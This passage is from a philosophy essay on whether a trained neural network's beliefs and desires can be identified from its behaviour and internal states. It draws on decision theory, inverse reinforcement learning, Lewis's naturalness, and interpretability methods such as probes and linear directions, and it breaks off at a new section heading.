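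A similar proof works for some agents that have no influence but do not maximize expected utility, such as a cautious agent that considers several sets of probabilities and judges each act by the set under which that act does worst. But an ordinary expected-utility maximizer without influence remains unidentifiable. In another paper, *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices.

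### When beliefs and desires concern the same propositions

Savage's approach also requires a sharp distinction between outcomes, which have value in themselves, and acts, whose value depends on what they are likely to lead to. Broome (1990) presents a strong objection to this distinction in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. One of Savage's outcomes was a refreshing swim with friends, but how much someone wants to swim depends on how likely they think they are to get cramp, and how much they mind cramp depends on how likely they think it is to make them drown.

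Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, does not make the distinction. It assigns both probability and desirability (Jeffrey's counterpart of utility) to propositions, such as "it rains". The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. The desirability of every proposition therefore depends on the agent's beliefs.

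In this theory, preferences do not fix probabilities even if they meet all the axioms. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, restated a theorem about how much freedom remains. If P and D are probabilities and desirabilities that represent an agent's preferences, so are:

P′(A) = P(A) × (cD(A) + d)

D′(A) = (aD(A) + b) / (cD(A) + d)

Here a, b, c and d are fixed numbers with ad greater than bc. The expression cD(A) + d must be positive for every proposition A and equal to 1 for a necessarily true proposition. The new probabilities are additive because P(A) and P(A) × D(A) are both additive over mutually exclusive propositions.

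For example, let a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/4 and d = 1, and let a proposition that is bound to be true have desirability 0.

| | P | D | P′ | D′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.6 | −2 | 0.3 | −4 |
| It stays dry | 0.4 | 3 | 0.7 | about 1.7 |

The probability of rain has again fallen from 0.6 to 0.3. The new numbers rank all propositions in the same order as the old ones, as long as every proposition originally had a desirability above −4.

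State-independence can't exclude this rival, because Jeffrey's theory has no separate class of outcomes to which the assumption could apply. But the probabilities can vary less than in Savage's framework. The rival multiplies the probabilities of equally desirable propositions by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. And if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, c has to be 0, since any other value would make some probability negative. The online discussion *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions this way of restoring uniqueness, along with treating judgements about which of two propositions is more probable as additional evidence. But a network's desires may have limits, and comparative judgements of probability are themselves beliefs that we would have to find.

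Richard Bradley's dissertation, *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), treats the lack of uniqueness as a formal statement of the general problem that observed behaviour does not settle which beliefs and desires we should attribute to people. Bradley looks for a solution in attitudes to conditional information, such as how much someone would want one thing given that another is true.

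### Degrees of belief that are not probabilities

In all the rivals so far, degrees of belief are probabilities. Zynda argued in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that the same preferences are also consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, as long as the agent uses a different rule to combine them with utilities.

We could measure belief on a scale from 1 to 10, for instance, by multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1. The network then believes to degree 6.4 that it will rain and to degree 4.6 that it will stay dry. These add up to 11, even though the network is certain that one or the other will happen, and certainty is 10 on this scale. If its rule is to subtract 1 from each degree of belief and divide the result by 9 before multiplying by the utility, it makes the same choices as before.

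Edward Elliott's draft *Realism and representations in decision theory* asks people who think that degrees of belief are psychologically real whether the alternatives describe different psychologies or one psychology in different notation. Moving to the 1-to-10 scale seems to change only the notation, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, because it preserves the order of the network's confidence in different things. It is much harder to say this of the 30% assignment, which makes rain less likely than dry weather and so gives the opposite answer about whether the network expects rain.

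### Inferring rewards from behaviour

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning method that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. A reward function represents these goals by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work together with parallel work in economics. Researchers in both fields try to infer from an agent's behaviour its rewards, its beliefs about what its actions lead to, and how much it discounts the future. They can't do this without further assumptions. In the standard model, agents choose better actions more often but not always. One can fit any behaviour perfectly in this model by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm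 of the probability that the agent takes it, but this reward only describes the agent as wanting to do what it does.

Even when the beliefs and the discounting are known, many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Suppose someone walks from the office to a shop and then home, and each step's reward counts 90% as much as the previous step's. If we add 9 to the reward for going to the shop and subtract 10 from the reward for leaving it, the two changes cancel, because the loss comes a step later and so counts for 9 when the walker sets out. Adding a bonus like this and taking it back later is called potential shaping, and it can be done for any situation.

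*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that behaviour alone never identifies rewards more precisely than this. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous ranges of situations and actions, and adds that rewards may also differ arbitrarily on events that have zero probability under the agent's policy. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers games, where it might be enough to find a reward that leads to roughly the same strategic behaviour. Observing one fixed pair of policies can be insufficient to find even such a reward.

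Changing the environment can reveal the difference. Suppose the road to the shop closes, and anyone who sets out ends up back at the office. The altered reward function still adds the extra 9 for setting out, and the 9 is never subtracted later, so a walker with that function may keep trying. The original function has no such incentive. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and others (2021) that observing an agent in two environments that work differently enough identifies its rewards up to a constant.

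Fixing the desires can also identify the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants only to win the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers could infer from where players served how likely they thought each serve was to succeed. More often, economists fix the beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that agents' probabilities match the real ones. If rain follows clouds like these 60% of the time, this assumption selects the 60% assignment, but it also rules out agents who are systematically wrong about the weather.

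### Agents that may plan badly

All these methods assume that we know how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which contains all the agent's rationality and biases. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner produces that policy from that reward function.

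Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because the planner could be one that produces that policy whatever the reward. Observing the agent in more environments therefore need not help, as it did with potential shaping. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella when it is cloudy. The natural explanation is that it wants to stay dry and plans reasonably well, but Armstrong and Mindermann list several others that always work:

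- **An indifferent planner.** The agent wants nothing and follows its policy anyway.
- **A greedy planner.** The reward is 1 for whatever action the policy recommends and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **An anti-greedy planner.** The reward is −1 for whatever the policy recommends and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
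- **The natural explanation reversed.** The agent wants to get wet, and its planner is exactly as good at avoiding what it wants as the natural planner is at achieving it.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably rule out these alternatives, even though they may seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function. Any compatible pair determines the policy, and a few short instructions can turn the policy into the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair. Each of these pairs is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Reversing an explanation takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the natural one.

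The proof depends on a programming language in which those instructions are short, since one could always invent a language that describes the natural explanation with a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they do not prove, that the natural explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to specify exactly how biased the agent is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and a full explanation of their behaviour would have to cover why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. Even if the natural explanation is not much more complex, the reversed explanation is enough to show that choosing the simplest explanation can't identify the right desires.

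Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must rely on shared normative assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Common-sense psychology already includes some of these assumptions. If it is a platitude that people tend to do what they believe will bring about what they want, then states that a planner reliably acts against are not desires, and the reversed explanation fails Lewis's definition outright. This helps a functionalist a good deal, but it doesn't determine how much of an agent's odd behaviour is due to bad planning and how much to odd desires, particularly if the definition allows some platitudes to be false.

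### What the network's interior could exclude

The simplicity result compares descriptions of an agent's behaviour, not how the agent produces it. The shortest way to describe the greedy planner's reward might be to work out what someone who wanted to stay dry would do, then give that action a reward of 1. We can check a trained network for such intermediate steps.

An experimenter could rule out the indifferent planner by finding a state that represents a goal, changing it and seeing the network pursue something else. Greedy planning would look doubtful if the choice depended on states that represent later consequences. With potential shaping, the experimenter might not need a second environment. If the network stores its predictions separately from its rewards, the experimenter could edit the prediction that setting out leads to the shop and observe what the network then does. These tests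 all require the network's goals and predictions to be separate enough to change one at a time.

Examining the network's interior may also show that neither the 60% nor the 30% assignment is right. To choose an act, the network needs only the products of probabilities and utilities, such as 0.6 × 5 = 3, which is also 0.3 × 10. Training might have produced a network that stores the 3 without calculating either factor. Then no separate states would play the roles of belief and desire, at least in this decision.

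Suppose instead that one unit carries the probability of rain and another the probability of dry weather, with the utilities as the strengths of their connections to the two acts. The rain unit's activation still doesn't settle what the network believes, because we can halve it and double the unit's outgoing connections without changing anything else in the network. The activation is then 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the connection for taking the umbrella in the rain is 10 instead of 5. Multiplying the dry unit's activation by 7/4 and its connections by 4/7 completes the 30% assignment. At other inputs the two rescaled activations won't add up to 1, which is some reason not to read them as probabilities. Dividing each by their total makes them add up to 1 without changing any choice.

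Swapping activations between inputs doesn't distinguish the assignments either. Each probability on the 30% assignment corresponds to exactly one on the 60% assignment, so transferring one transfers the other. The same is true of the 1-to-10 scale. To exclude the 30% assignment, we have to connect the rain unit to something besides choice, such as how often it rains when the unit has a given activation. If it rains 60% of the time when the activation is 0.6, the 60% assignment makes the network well calibrated, but the network might still underestimate rain and hate getting wet.

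A network that can describe its beliefs might report that rain is 60% likely. But reporting is also an act, and on the 30% assignment the network could give the same report because it values doing so. The report therefore helps us choose between the assignments only if we assume the network is sincere. Utilities that researchers infer from a language model's choices depend on similar assumptions. If such assumptions don't exclude every rival assignment, a functionalist needs another reason to prefer one set of contents. Lewis thought that some contents are more natural than others, which could provide one.

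## Ranking the candidates by naturalness

If several sets of states fit a definition of belief and desire, or several contents fit the same states, we could prefer the most natural ones. A property is natural to the extent that the things that have it really are alike. For instance, being made of silver is more natural than being grue, a word Nelson Goodman invented. On a simple version of his definition, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before then. An emerald in a museum and a sapphire that stays buried until 2060 are both grue, though they are different colours.

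Lewis began to use naturalness in this way in the early 1980s, partly in response to Hilary Putnam's argument about what words refer to. That argument also applies to words such as "clouds" and "causes", which role-based definitions of belief and desire take for granted.

### Cats, cherries and reference

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam reinterprets the sentence "A cat is on a mat". What "cat" and "mat" refer to on the new interpretation depends on the situation:

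| Situation | "Cat" refers to | "Mat" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees |
| A cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks |

In the first kind of situation, which includes the actual one, the sentence is true because a cherry is on a tree. In the second, it is true because a cat is on a mat. In the third, it is false because no cherry is on a quark. The sentence is therefore true in exactly the same possible situations as before, even though "cat" now refers to cherries in the actual situation.

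Putnam extended the argument to a whole language by reshuffling all the things it describes, much as we can reshuffle the umbrella network's hidden states. Even if we knew which sentences would be true in each possible situation, we would not know what the individual words refer to.

In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis traces the problem to a view he calls global descriptivism. This view interprets every word at once, by looking for whatever would make our total theory true, whereas Lewis's own method keeps the meanings of old words fixed. Stalnaker (2004) explains in *Lewis on Intentionality* that the theory then has the same content as the Ramsey sentence we get by replacing all its non-logical words with variables. Newman considered this extreme case, and almost any world with enough things in it makes such a sentence true. A theory that passed every test we could give it could then hardly be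 false. Lewis finds this incredible and concludes that something else must limit what our words refer to.

### Putnam's "just more theory" reply

Suppose we propose that "cat" refers to the animals that cause us to use the word. Putnam would reply that this proposal is just more theory. We can add it to everything else we believe and find an interpretation that makes all of it true by reinterpreting "cause". If we propose instead that words refer to natural properties, we can reinterpret "natural" in the same way.

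Lewis replies that the right interpretation has to obey the constraint itself, not just make our statement of the constraint true. Suppose that on a perverse interpretation, "natural" means "mentioned in this interpretation". The sentence "Our words refer to natural properties" is then true on that interpretation. But the interpretation still assigns unnatural properties to our words, so the constraint excludes it, whether or not anyone has stated the constraint or knows about it.

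A sceptic can then ask how the words in Lewis's reply get their meanings. *Putnam's Paradox* concedes that the sceptic can keep asking this without ever losing the debate. But the person answering may still have described the right constraint, using words that refer to what they do because of that constraint. Stalnaker finds this persuasive, since any theory of how language relates to the world has to be stated in a language that already relates to it.

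Lewis thinks the "just more theory" reply is tempting because we suppose that we decide what our words refer to. If we did, any constraint would come from something we said or thought, and Putnam could add it to our total theory. Lewis concludes that our decisions do not determine what our words refer to, or even how their reference is determined.

Many different constraints are possible. Lewis preferred to include causal connections in the descriptions we associate with words, so he looked elsewhere for an outside constraint. He adopted G. H. Merrill's suggestion that some things are more eligible than others to be what our words refer to, because they are more natural. Philosophers now call this view reference magnetism. *New Work* (1983) compares a cat named Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is much more eligible because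 the density and chemical composition of matter change abruptly at his edges, and because many more chains of causes and effects meet in him.

Eligibility can be outweighed, as when "grue" refers to a fairly unnatural property because we explicitly defined it that way. But if only a small minority of properties are eligible, a theory can once again be false, because there may be no eligible interpretation that makes it true. In a later paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, Bas van Fraassen describes Lewis's solution as "anti-nominalism" because it requires that some classes of things be natural and others arbitrary, not merely that classes exist. Stalnaker considers this commitment hard to reject, since it leaves open which properties are natural.

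### Restricting realizers

The most direct way to use naturalness in a role-based definition is to restrict which inner states the variables can stand for. The umbrella network's Ramsey sentence would then begin "there are two sufficiently natural states such that". Båve says in *Self-Consciousness and Reductive Functionalism* that functional definitions need such an assumption to avoid being trivial, though he leaves it implicit in the definitions he writes out.

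The restriction would exclude many of the earlier counterexamples, such as Putnam's rock and Godfrey-Smith's bucket, which depend on grouping together miscellaneous physical states.

Naturalness might also make up for missing platitudes. Suppose our theory includes a platitude that clouds cause the belief, but none about what causes the desire to stay dry. Codings 1 and 6 then both fit the umbrella network. Coding 1 identifies the desire with the value of a single unit, and coding 6 identifies it with a match between the two units. If we count single-unit values as more natural than matches, only coding 1 is left.

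The variant of the network whose hidden units hold a sum and a difference gives the opposite result, because there only coding 6's "desire" has its own unit. So restricting the candidates to natural states helps only if we are right about which states of a network are natural.

### Ranking contents

Lewis used naturalness differently when he turned from words to thoughts. He assumed we already know which states play which causal roles, and asked what those states are about. Part of the answer comes from what he calls principles of fit. An intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up, and round things in front of the eyes should typically cause the visual experience of something round.

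He argued that these principles leave room for perverse interpretations. An interpretation assigns each possible world a probability and a desirability. The probabilities represent the subject's dispositions to form beliefs, and the desirabilities represent the subject's basic values. An interpretation fits if, whatever evidence the subject receives, the subject then does something at least as good as any alternative, judged by the resulting beliefs and those values.

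Take two worlds in which the subject has the same evidence and does the same things. They differ only in whether places the subject never sees are pleasant or horrible. We can exchange the numbers assigned to the two worlds:

| Unseen places | Original probability | Original desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 0.19 | 10 | 0.01 | −10 |
| Horrible | 0.01 | −10 | 0.19 | 10 |

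On both interpretations, the two worlds have a total probability of 0.2 and a probability-weighted average desirability of 9. The subject's evidence and behaviour are also the same in both worlds, so the two interpretations fit equally well. On the original interpretation, the subject expects unseen places to be pleasant and hopes that they are, whereas on the new one the subject expects them to be horrible and is glad about it.

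Lewis admitted that this model of a thinker leaves a lot out, including the role of intentions and the limits of people's logical abilities. He conjectured that perverse interpretations would still fit if these things were added. To exclude these interpretations, he added principles of charity, which favour giving people attitudes that would be reasonable given the lives they have lived. If someone has lived under deceptive conditions, charity may require us to attribute false beliefs to them.

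Charity includes a preference for natural contents. We take people to expect emeralds to be green, not grue. We also take them to want a long life, rather than a life lasting an even number of weeks if they were born on a Monday and a long life otherwise.

Lewis applied the same idea to a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Quaddition is like addition for small numbers, but its result is 5 if any of the numbers exceeds a certain bound. The puzzle is what makes it true that someone who sees a plus sign intends to add and not to quadd. They may never have worked with numbers large enough for the results to differ, and we could interpret anything they say as an instruction to quadd.

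Lewis answers that instances of adding are alike in a way that instances of quadding are not, so adding is the more eligible thing to intend. People can intend to quadd, but only if they do or think something that fits quaddition better than addition. If nothing favours either interpretation, they intend to add.

### Success with one does not guarantee the other

Suppose we have restricted the realizers and agree that the umbrella network's belief is the state of h₁ being at 1. This doesn't settle the belief's content, which could be that it will rain, or that it will rain if the date is before 2050 and stay dry otherwise. If nobody runs the network after 2049, both contents fit the same causes and effects. The state is equally natural under either content, so we can only choose between the contents by comparing how natural the contents themselves are.

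Suppose instead that we have ranked the contents and agree that some state of the network is a belief about rain. We may still not know whether that state is present when h₁ exceeds 0.5 or when h₁ + 0.2h₂ does. The naturalness of rain can't settle this, because both candidates would be about rain. A state with a natural content also need not be natural itself. A spy can hide "the train leaves at noon" in every ninth letter of a seed catalogue, and a network might similarly encode rain in a scattered region of its activation space. A rule that allowed only natural realizers would then exclude the correct state.

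Some rival assignments agree on both the realizer and the subject matter. In the 60% and 30% assignments, the same unit represents a probability of rain, and rain is equally natural in both. Lewis's principles of charity might still count against the 30% assignment, because it makes an ordinary prize worth more in the rain. But that objection would rest on our judgement about what it makes sense to want, which needn't involve naturalness.

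### How far is a belief from physics?

Lewis needed degrees of naturalness because the two obvious ways to draw a sharp line between natural and unnatural properties count either too few properties as natural or too many. Only a few properties are perfectly natural, such as having unit charge (his example in *New Work*), and most of our words clearly refer to less natural ones.Liberalizing the standard to include every property we can define in finitely many steps from the perfectly natural ones would let in grue and a great many other contrived properties.

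He says that quadding is "worse by a disjunction" than adding, which suggests measuring how natural a property is by the length of its shortest definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. Length is only a fair measure of naturalness if the vocabulary we start from is already natural. Suppose "bleen" applies to things that are blue if someone examines them before 2050, and green if nobody does. Defining "grue" and "bleen" in terms of "green" and "blue" requires a clause about the date, but so does defining "green" and "blue" in terms of "grue" and "bleen".

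Defining the candidates in the vocabulary of physics would avoid that arbitrariness, but the definitions would be enormous. "h₁ exceeds 0.5" is short in the vocabulary of activations. In terms of charges and distances, its definition would have to describe a pattern of electrons in a memory chip and everything that makes the pattern count as the value of h₁. The definition of "h₁ + 0.2h₂ exceeds 0.5" would be somewhat longer, but it is hard to say how much that difference should matter when both are so long.

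If we run the same network on a different kind of chip, the physical definition of a state changes. A definition that covered every kind of hardware would have to list all the possibilities, joined by "or", and the list might never end. A realizer functionalist can avoid this by defining the state separately for each machine, as Lewis did for each species or person. But a role functionalist who wants all these machines to share one natural property needs a better measure of naturalness than the length of the property's definition in the vocabulary of physics.

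Short definitions can also pick out things with little in common. "Not an electron" is very short, but it is true of protons, clouds and pianos. Cats resemble each other much more closely, although a definition of "cat" in terms of particles would be extremely long. Lewis mentions other marks of naturalness, such as belonging only to things with clear boundaries. These seem more promising for cats than definition length does, though he gives no rule for combining them into one score.

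Some philosophers would rather not start with perfectly natural properties. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes changes to several of Lewis's theories, including his theory of reference, so that they no longer depend on these properties.

### When numbers fit better than clouds

Williams (2005) argues that the appeal to eligibility is not ad hoc but has severe limitations. The most serious is that the most eligible interpretation may be one nobody intended.

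For example, suppose a theory's only claim is that a wet day follows every cloudy day. We can reinterpret "days" as whole numbers, "cloudy" as "even", "wet" as "odd" and "follows" as "is one more than". The claim then becomes that an odd number comes right after every even number, which is true. Defining "even" in arithmetic takes one short line, whereas defining "cloudy" in terms of particles would take very many. If arithmetic counts as natural vocabulary, the numerical interpretation does better on eligibility. It may also fit the theory better, because a dry day sometimes follows a cloudy one.

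We can use mathematical logic to do something similar for much richer theories. Suppose a theory is consistent, can be stated in first-order logic, and has axioms that a computer could list. Then we can define an interpretation in arithmetic that makes the theory true of the whole numbers. The definition of each word may need to be about as long as the theory's list of axioms, but that could still be much shorter than a definition of "cat" or "believes" in the vocabulary of physics.

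Numbers may not be natural enough to be what our words refer to, but we would need a reason for thinking so that has nothing to do with the length of definitions. Another reply is that words refer to things that cause us to use them, which numbers don't. Lewis can't easily say this, because he treats causal connections as part of the descriptions we associate with words, and a numerical interpretation reinterprets those descriptions too.

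The numerical interpretation is less of a threat to the search for realizers. As long as "causes" keeps its meaning, the number 4 can't be the umbrella network's belief, because it doesn't cause the network to do anything. But we can only rely on "causes" to keep its meaning if something has already ruled out the numerical interpretation of our own language.

### Natural contents and reasonable thinkers

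In *New Work*, Lewis says that we should interpret people's thoughts first, and then interpret their language by looking at what they believe and want when they communicate. Reference magnetism is therefore not a basic principle about words for Lewis, though philosophers often treat it as one. Naturalness still helps select word meanings. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, a theory of meaning must first match each sentence with the right content, and eligibility is a further test that favours theories assigning more natural referents to individual words.

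If words get their meanings from thoughts, there is some reason to doubt that natural properties also attract words directly. Cooks count tomatoes as vegetables, though botanists count them as fruit. The cooks' category is probably less natural, but cooks all use it and expect each other to, so there seems to be no need for naturalness to pull their word "vegetable" towards a botanical category.

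On another reading, naturalness matters because reasonable people generalize in natural terms. Someone who has seen a hundred green emeralds should expect the next one to be green. An interpretation on which they expect it to be grue attributes to them a strange way of learning from experience. Brian Weatherson reads Lewis roughly this way, treating naturalness as one part of what makes an interpretation rational. This reading explains why naturalness should affect what thoughts are about. It also makes numerical interpretations less of a problem, since it would be unreasonable to look at a dark sky and form a belief about even numbers.

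It is less clear what a network believes when it generalizes in an unreasonable way. Suppose every photograph of a rainy day in a network's training data had the same photographer's watermark, and one of the network's units responds to clouds or to the watermark. When the network sees the watermark on a photograph of a clear sky, it takes an umbrella. We could say that it falsely believes that it will rain, or that it correctly believes that there are either clouds or a watermark. The first content is more natural, but the second fits the unit's causes better. Lewis says that fit and eligibility trade off, but he doesn't say at what rate, and the answer here depends on the rate.

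Lewis denied that the preference for natural contents was a discovery about human psychology. He thought that part of what makes something a content is that it belongs to the best overall interpretation, and that naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation good. If so, any correct interpretation of a network already gives some weight to naturalness, and an experiment showing that networks usually have natural contents would not be independent evidence for the preference.

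Stalnaker raises another difficulty for applying Lewis's answer to thoughts. In Putnam's puzzle, naturalness restricts which properties the words of a language can stand for. Lewis did not want to assume that we think in an inner language, so it is not obvious what naturalness should restrict in thought. We might say that it restricts the properties people take themselves to have, or want to have. To say this of a neural network, we would first have to show that its states have contents that separate into things and properties, instead of only distinguishing some whole situations from others.

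### Does functionalism need mental properties to be natural already?

In *Self-Consciousness* (1997), George Bealer argues that functionalists who use naturalness to save their definitions must give up the reduction of the mental to the physical. He begins with people's awareness of their own mental states. A good psychological theory might include the claim that anyone who is in pain and introspects will be aware of being in pain. If we replace "is in pain" with a variable for some physical state, the theory implies that they will be aware of being in that physical state. But people in pain are not usually aware that particular nerve fibres are firing. Similarly, if the umbrella network could reflect on its own beliefs, a definition of this kind might imply that it thinks "h₁ is at 1" when it should be thinking "I believe that it will rain".

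McCullagh (2000), in *Functionalism and Self-Consciousness*, replies that we don't have to use the same variable in both places. He suggests that people think of their pain as whatever physical state plays the role of pain in them. The obvious way to write this into the theory leads to a regress, because the full description of pain's role includes the clause we are trying to write. McCullagh avoids the regress by using a simpler theory that leaves out all thoughts about mental states. He argues that this theory is enough for people to identify pain, because they can pick out a state without knowing everything about its role.

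Michael Tooley proposed using one kind of variable for properties in the world and another for the concepts people use to think about them. Bealer (2001), in *The Self-Consciousness Argument*, replies that the concept that is supposed to fit the definition of pain is the ordinary concept of pain, so the definition relies on mental concepts it was supposed to construct from physical states. He also says that Tooley's definition, as written, fails to pick out a single concept, because a concept that applies to nothing also satisfies it. Båve agrees that Bealer has refuted the standard definitions but suggests that a functionalist can define concepts by their psychological roles as well.

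Bealer's argument about naturalness is separate. Suppose that there is a relation called thunking, with this definition:

x thunks p if and only if x thinks p′, where p′ is p with "thinking" and "thunking" exchanged throughout.

For most thoughts, the exchange makes no difference, so anyone who thinks that it will rain also thunks that it will rain. But someone who thinks that they are thinking thunks that they are thunking. If we exchange the two words throughout a psychological theory, the new theory is true in the same circumstances as the original. Both relations therefore satisfy the Ramsified definition of thinking. Bealer constructs similar counterparts of desire and the other attitudes, so a longer theory doesn't pick out a unique relation either.

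However, the two relations differ if someone can think that they are thinking without thinking that they are thunking, because such a person does not thunk that they are thinking.

Thunking's definition mentions thunking, so one might doubt that such a relation exists. Bealer tries to make it plausible with a story in which Richard Nixon watches a man on closed-circuit television and names whatever relation the man is describing. The man turns out to be Nixon, so his description is about itself. Bealer admits that he has not proved that thunking differs from thinking. His case rests partly on the intuition that two people who introduced names in this way would name two different relations. The two relations couldn't both be thinking, and it would be odd if only one of them was. McCullagh doubts that anyone has thoughts whose contents refer to themselves in this way.

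Bealer thinks that if we accept the example, we can save the definition only by requiring thinking to be a natural property and thunking not to be one. He concludes that mental properties are natural in their own right and nonphysical, so the reduction fails.

This conclusion seems too strong. We can exclude thunking if thinking is more natural, even if thinking isn't perfectly natural, and a fairly natural property could still depend entirely on physics. But it is hard to say what makes thinking more natural. We can't appeal to thunking's longer definition, because a person thinks p if and only if they thunk p′. Whichever word we start with, the other needs the longer definition, just as with "green" and "grue".

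A reductive functionalist could instead compare the physical states that realize the two relations. Bealer doubts that physiology would ever recognize a natural relation between people and propositions, and he says much the same about finding natural physical properties of this kind in computers. Lewis's separation of roles from contents offers a partial answer. The realizers could be ordinary physical states, such as h₁ being at 1, and an interpretation would assign propositions to them. The problem would return when we interpreted the thoughts of a network that thinks about its own thinking. We would need a reason to say that those thoughts are about thinking and not about thunking, and we could not simply argue that thinking is natural because it is a mental property.

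## Measuring naturalness inside a trained network

Researchers who search trained networks favour states that are carried by a single unit or direction, have short descriptions, are present only occasionally, or recur in other networks. They rarely use the word "natural", but any of these preferences could serve as a measurable stand-in for naturalness. A useful stand-in must exclude gerrymandered states without excluding the real belief or desire. We also need a reason to trust it, because a state can be easy to find without marking any real division in the network.

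### Single units

In most networks, each unit adds up its inputs and applies a threshold or similar non-linear rule to the total. The network applies this rule to each unit's total separately, never to a mixture of two units' totals, so the units are more than a convenient choice of coordinates. This is some reason to prefer coding 1 to coding 6, whose "desire" is a match between two units.

The reason is weaker for language models. Researchers often look for states in the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer of a transformer updates by adding its results, and no threshold acts on those numbers one at a time.

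A second umbrella network, which we can call the agreement network, shows a more basic problem. One of its hidden units, g₁, copies the clouds input, and the other, g₂, is 1 when the clouds and reward inputs agree. The output unit works as in the original network.

| Clouds | Dryness rewarded | Original network (h₁, h₂) | Agreement network (g₁, g₂) | Takes umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | no |
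| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | no |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | no |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | yes |

The two networks behave identically and have the same output connections, but no unit in the agreement network carries the reward setting. Dryness is rewarded exactly when g₁ and g₂ have the same value, so the reward setting is now a more complicated property than agreement.

If our theory doesn't specify what causes the desire to stay dry and we prefer single units, the desire varies with the reward setting in the original network and with agreement in the agreement network. This might be right, since the two networks work differently inside. But if the theory includes the claim that the reward setting produces the desire, the only state of the agreement network that fits is "g₁ and g₂ have the same value". A rule that allows only single units would exclude that state, leaving the agreement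 network with no desire.

### Does the route from the inputs settle it?

The original network gets its hidden values by copying each input in one step, but no network can compute agreement that quickly. Whatever weights we choose, the weighted sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as those for (1, 0) and (0, 1). So if the sums for both agreeing cases are above a threshold, the sum for at least one disagreeing case is above it too. The agreement network therefore needs an extra layer, perhaps with one unit that detects whether at least one input is 1 and another that detects whether both are.

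If we measure simplicity by counting steps from the inputs, the reward setting is simpler than agreement in both networks. This measure breaks the symmetry and doesn't depend on how the hidden layer stores information.

The number of steps a network needs to compute a state depends on how its inputs encode information. If a sensor sent a 1 whenever the reward setting matched the weather, the network would get agreement in one step and would have to work out the reward setting. Language models receive words, so neither clouds nor rewards are one step away from their inputs. A model can detect the word "rain" in far fewer steps than it needs to work out that the characters in a story are about to get wet. Counting steps would therefore favor the superficial state that detects the word over the one that seems more like a belief about rain.

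### Directions that the next layer can read

The case for linear directions rests on what the next layer can use. Each unit in that layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the current activations, so it can respond immediately to any state that a direction marks off. In the original umbrella network, it can't respond immediately to agreement, because no weighted sum separates the agreeing cases from the others. What the network can do in this respect doesn't depend on the methods its investigators use. The earlier finding that linear maps fitted a Pythia model well only once it had learned its task also supports this case.

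Requiring linearity still leaves several candidates, since "h₁ is greater than 0.5" and "h₁ + 0.2h₂ is greater than 0.5" are both linear. Agreement also becomes linear if we give the original network a third hidden unit, h₃, that is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The sum 1 − h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃ is then 1 when the inputs agree and 0 when they don't.

Larger networks have many such extra units. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store and make available to linear readers can grow exponentially with the number of units. It also notes that the next layer has only one linear reader per unit. The next layer may therefore leave most of the available directions unread, so it would be more informative to ask which directions it does read than which it could.

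We could also prefer directions that need smaller weights. With the third unit in place, reading agreement takes a weight of 2, while reading the reward setting takes a weight of 1 on h₂. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a similar difference in a toy network. The largest weight needed to read one input feature was 4, but reading whether exactly one of two features was present took a weight of about 13. A probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights would therefore probably find the single feature.

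This matters when the training examples don't distinguish between the two properties. Suppose someone trains a probe to detect clouds, using only days without a reward. On those days there are clouds exactly when the two inputs disagree, so the probe could learn either property. On days with a reward, the two give opposite answers. Preferring small weights would solve the problem in the original network. But if we add the same third unit to the agreement network, the probe needs smaller weights to detect agreement than to detect the reward setting.

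Some states may also need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular features, which the model represents as positions on a circle, using at least two coordinates. The paper still calls these features linear because they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, but a search for single directions would find only parts of them.

### Parasite features

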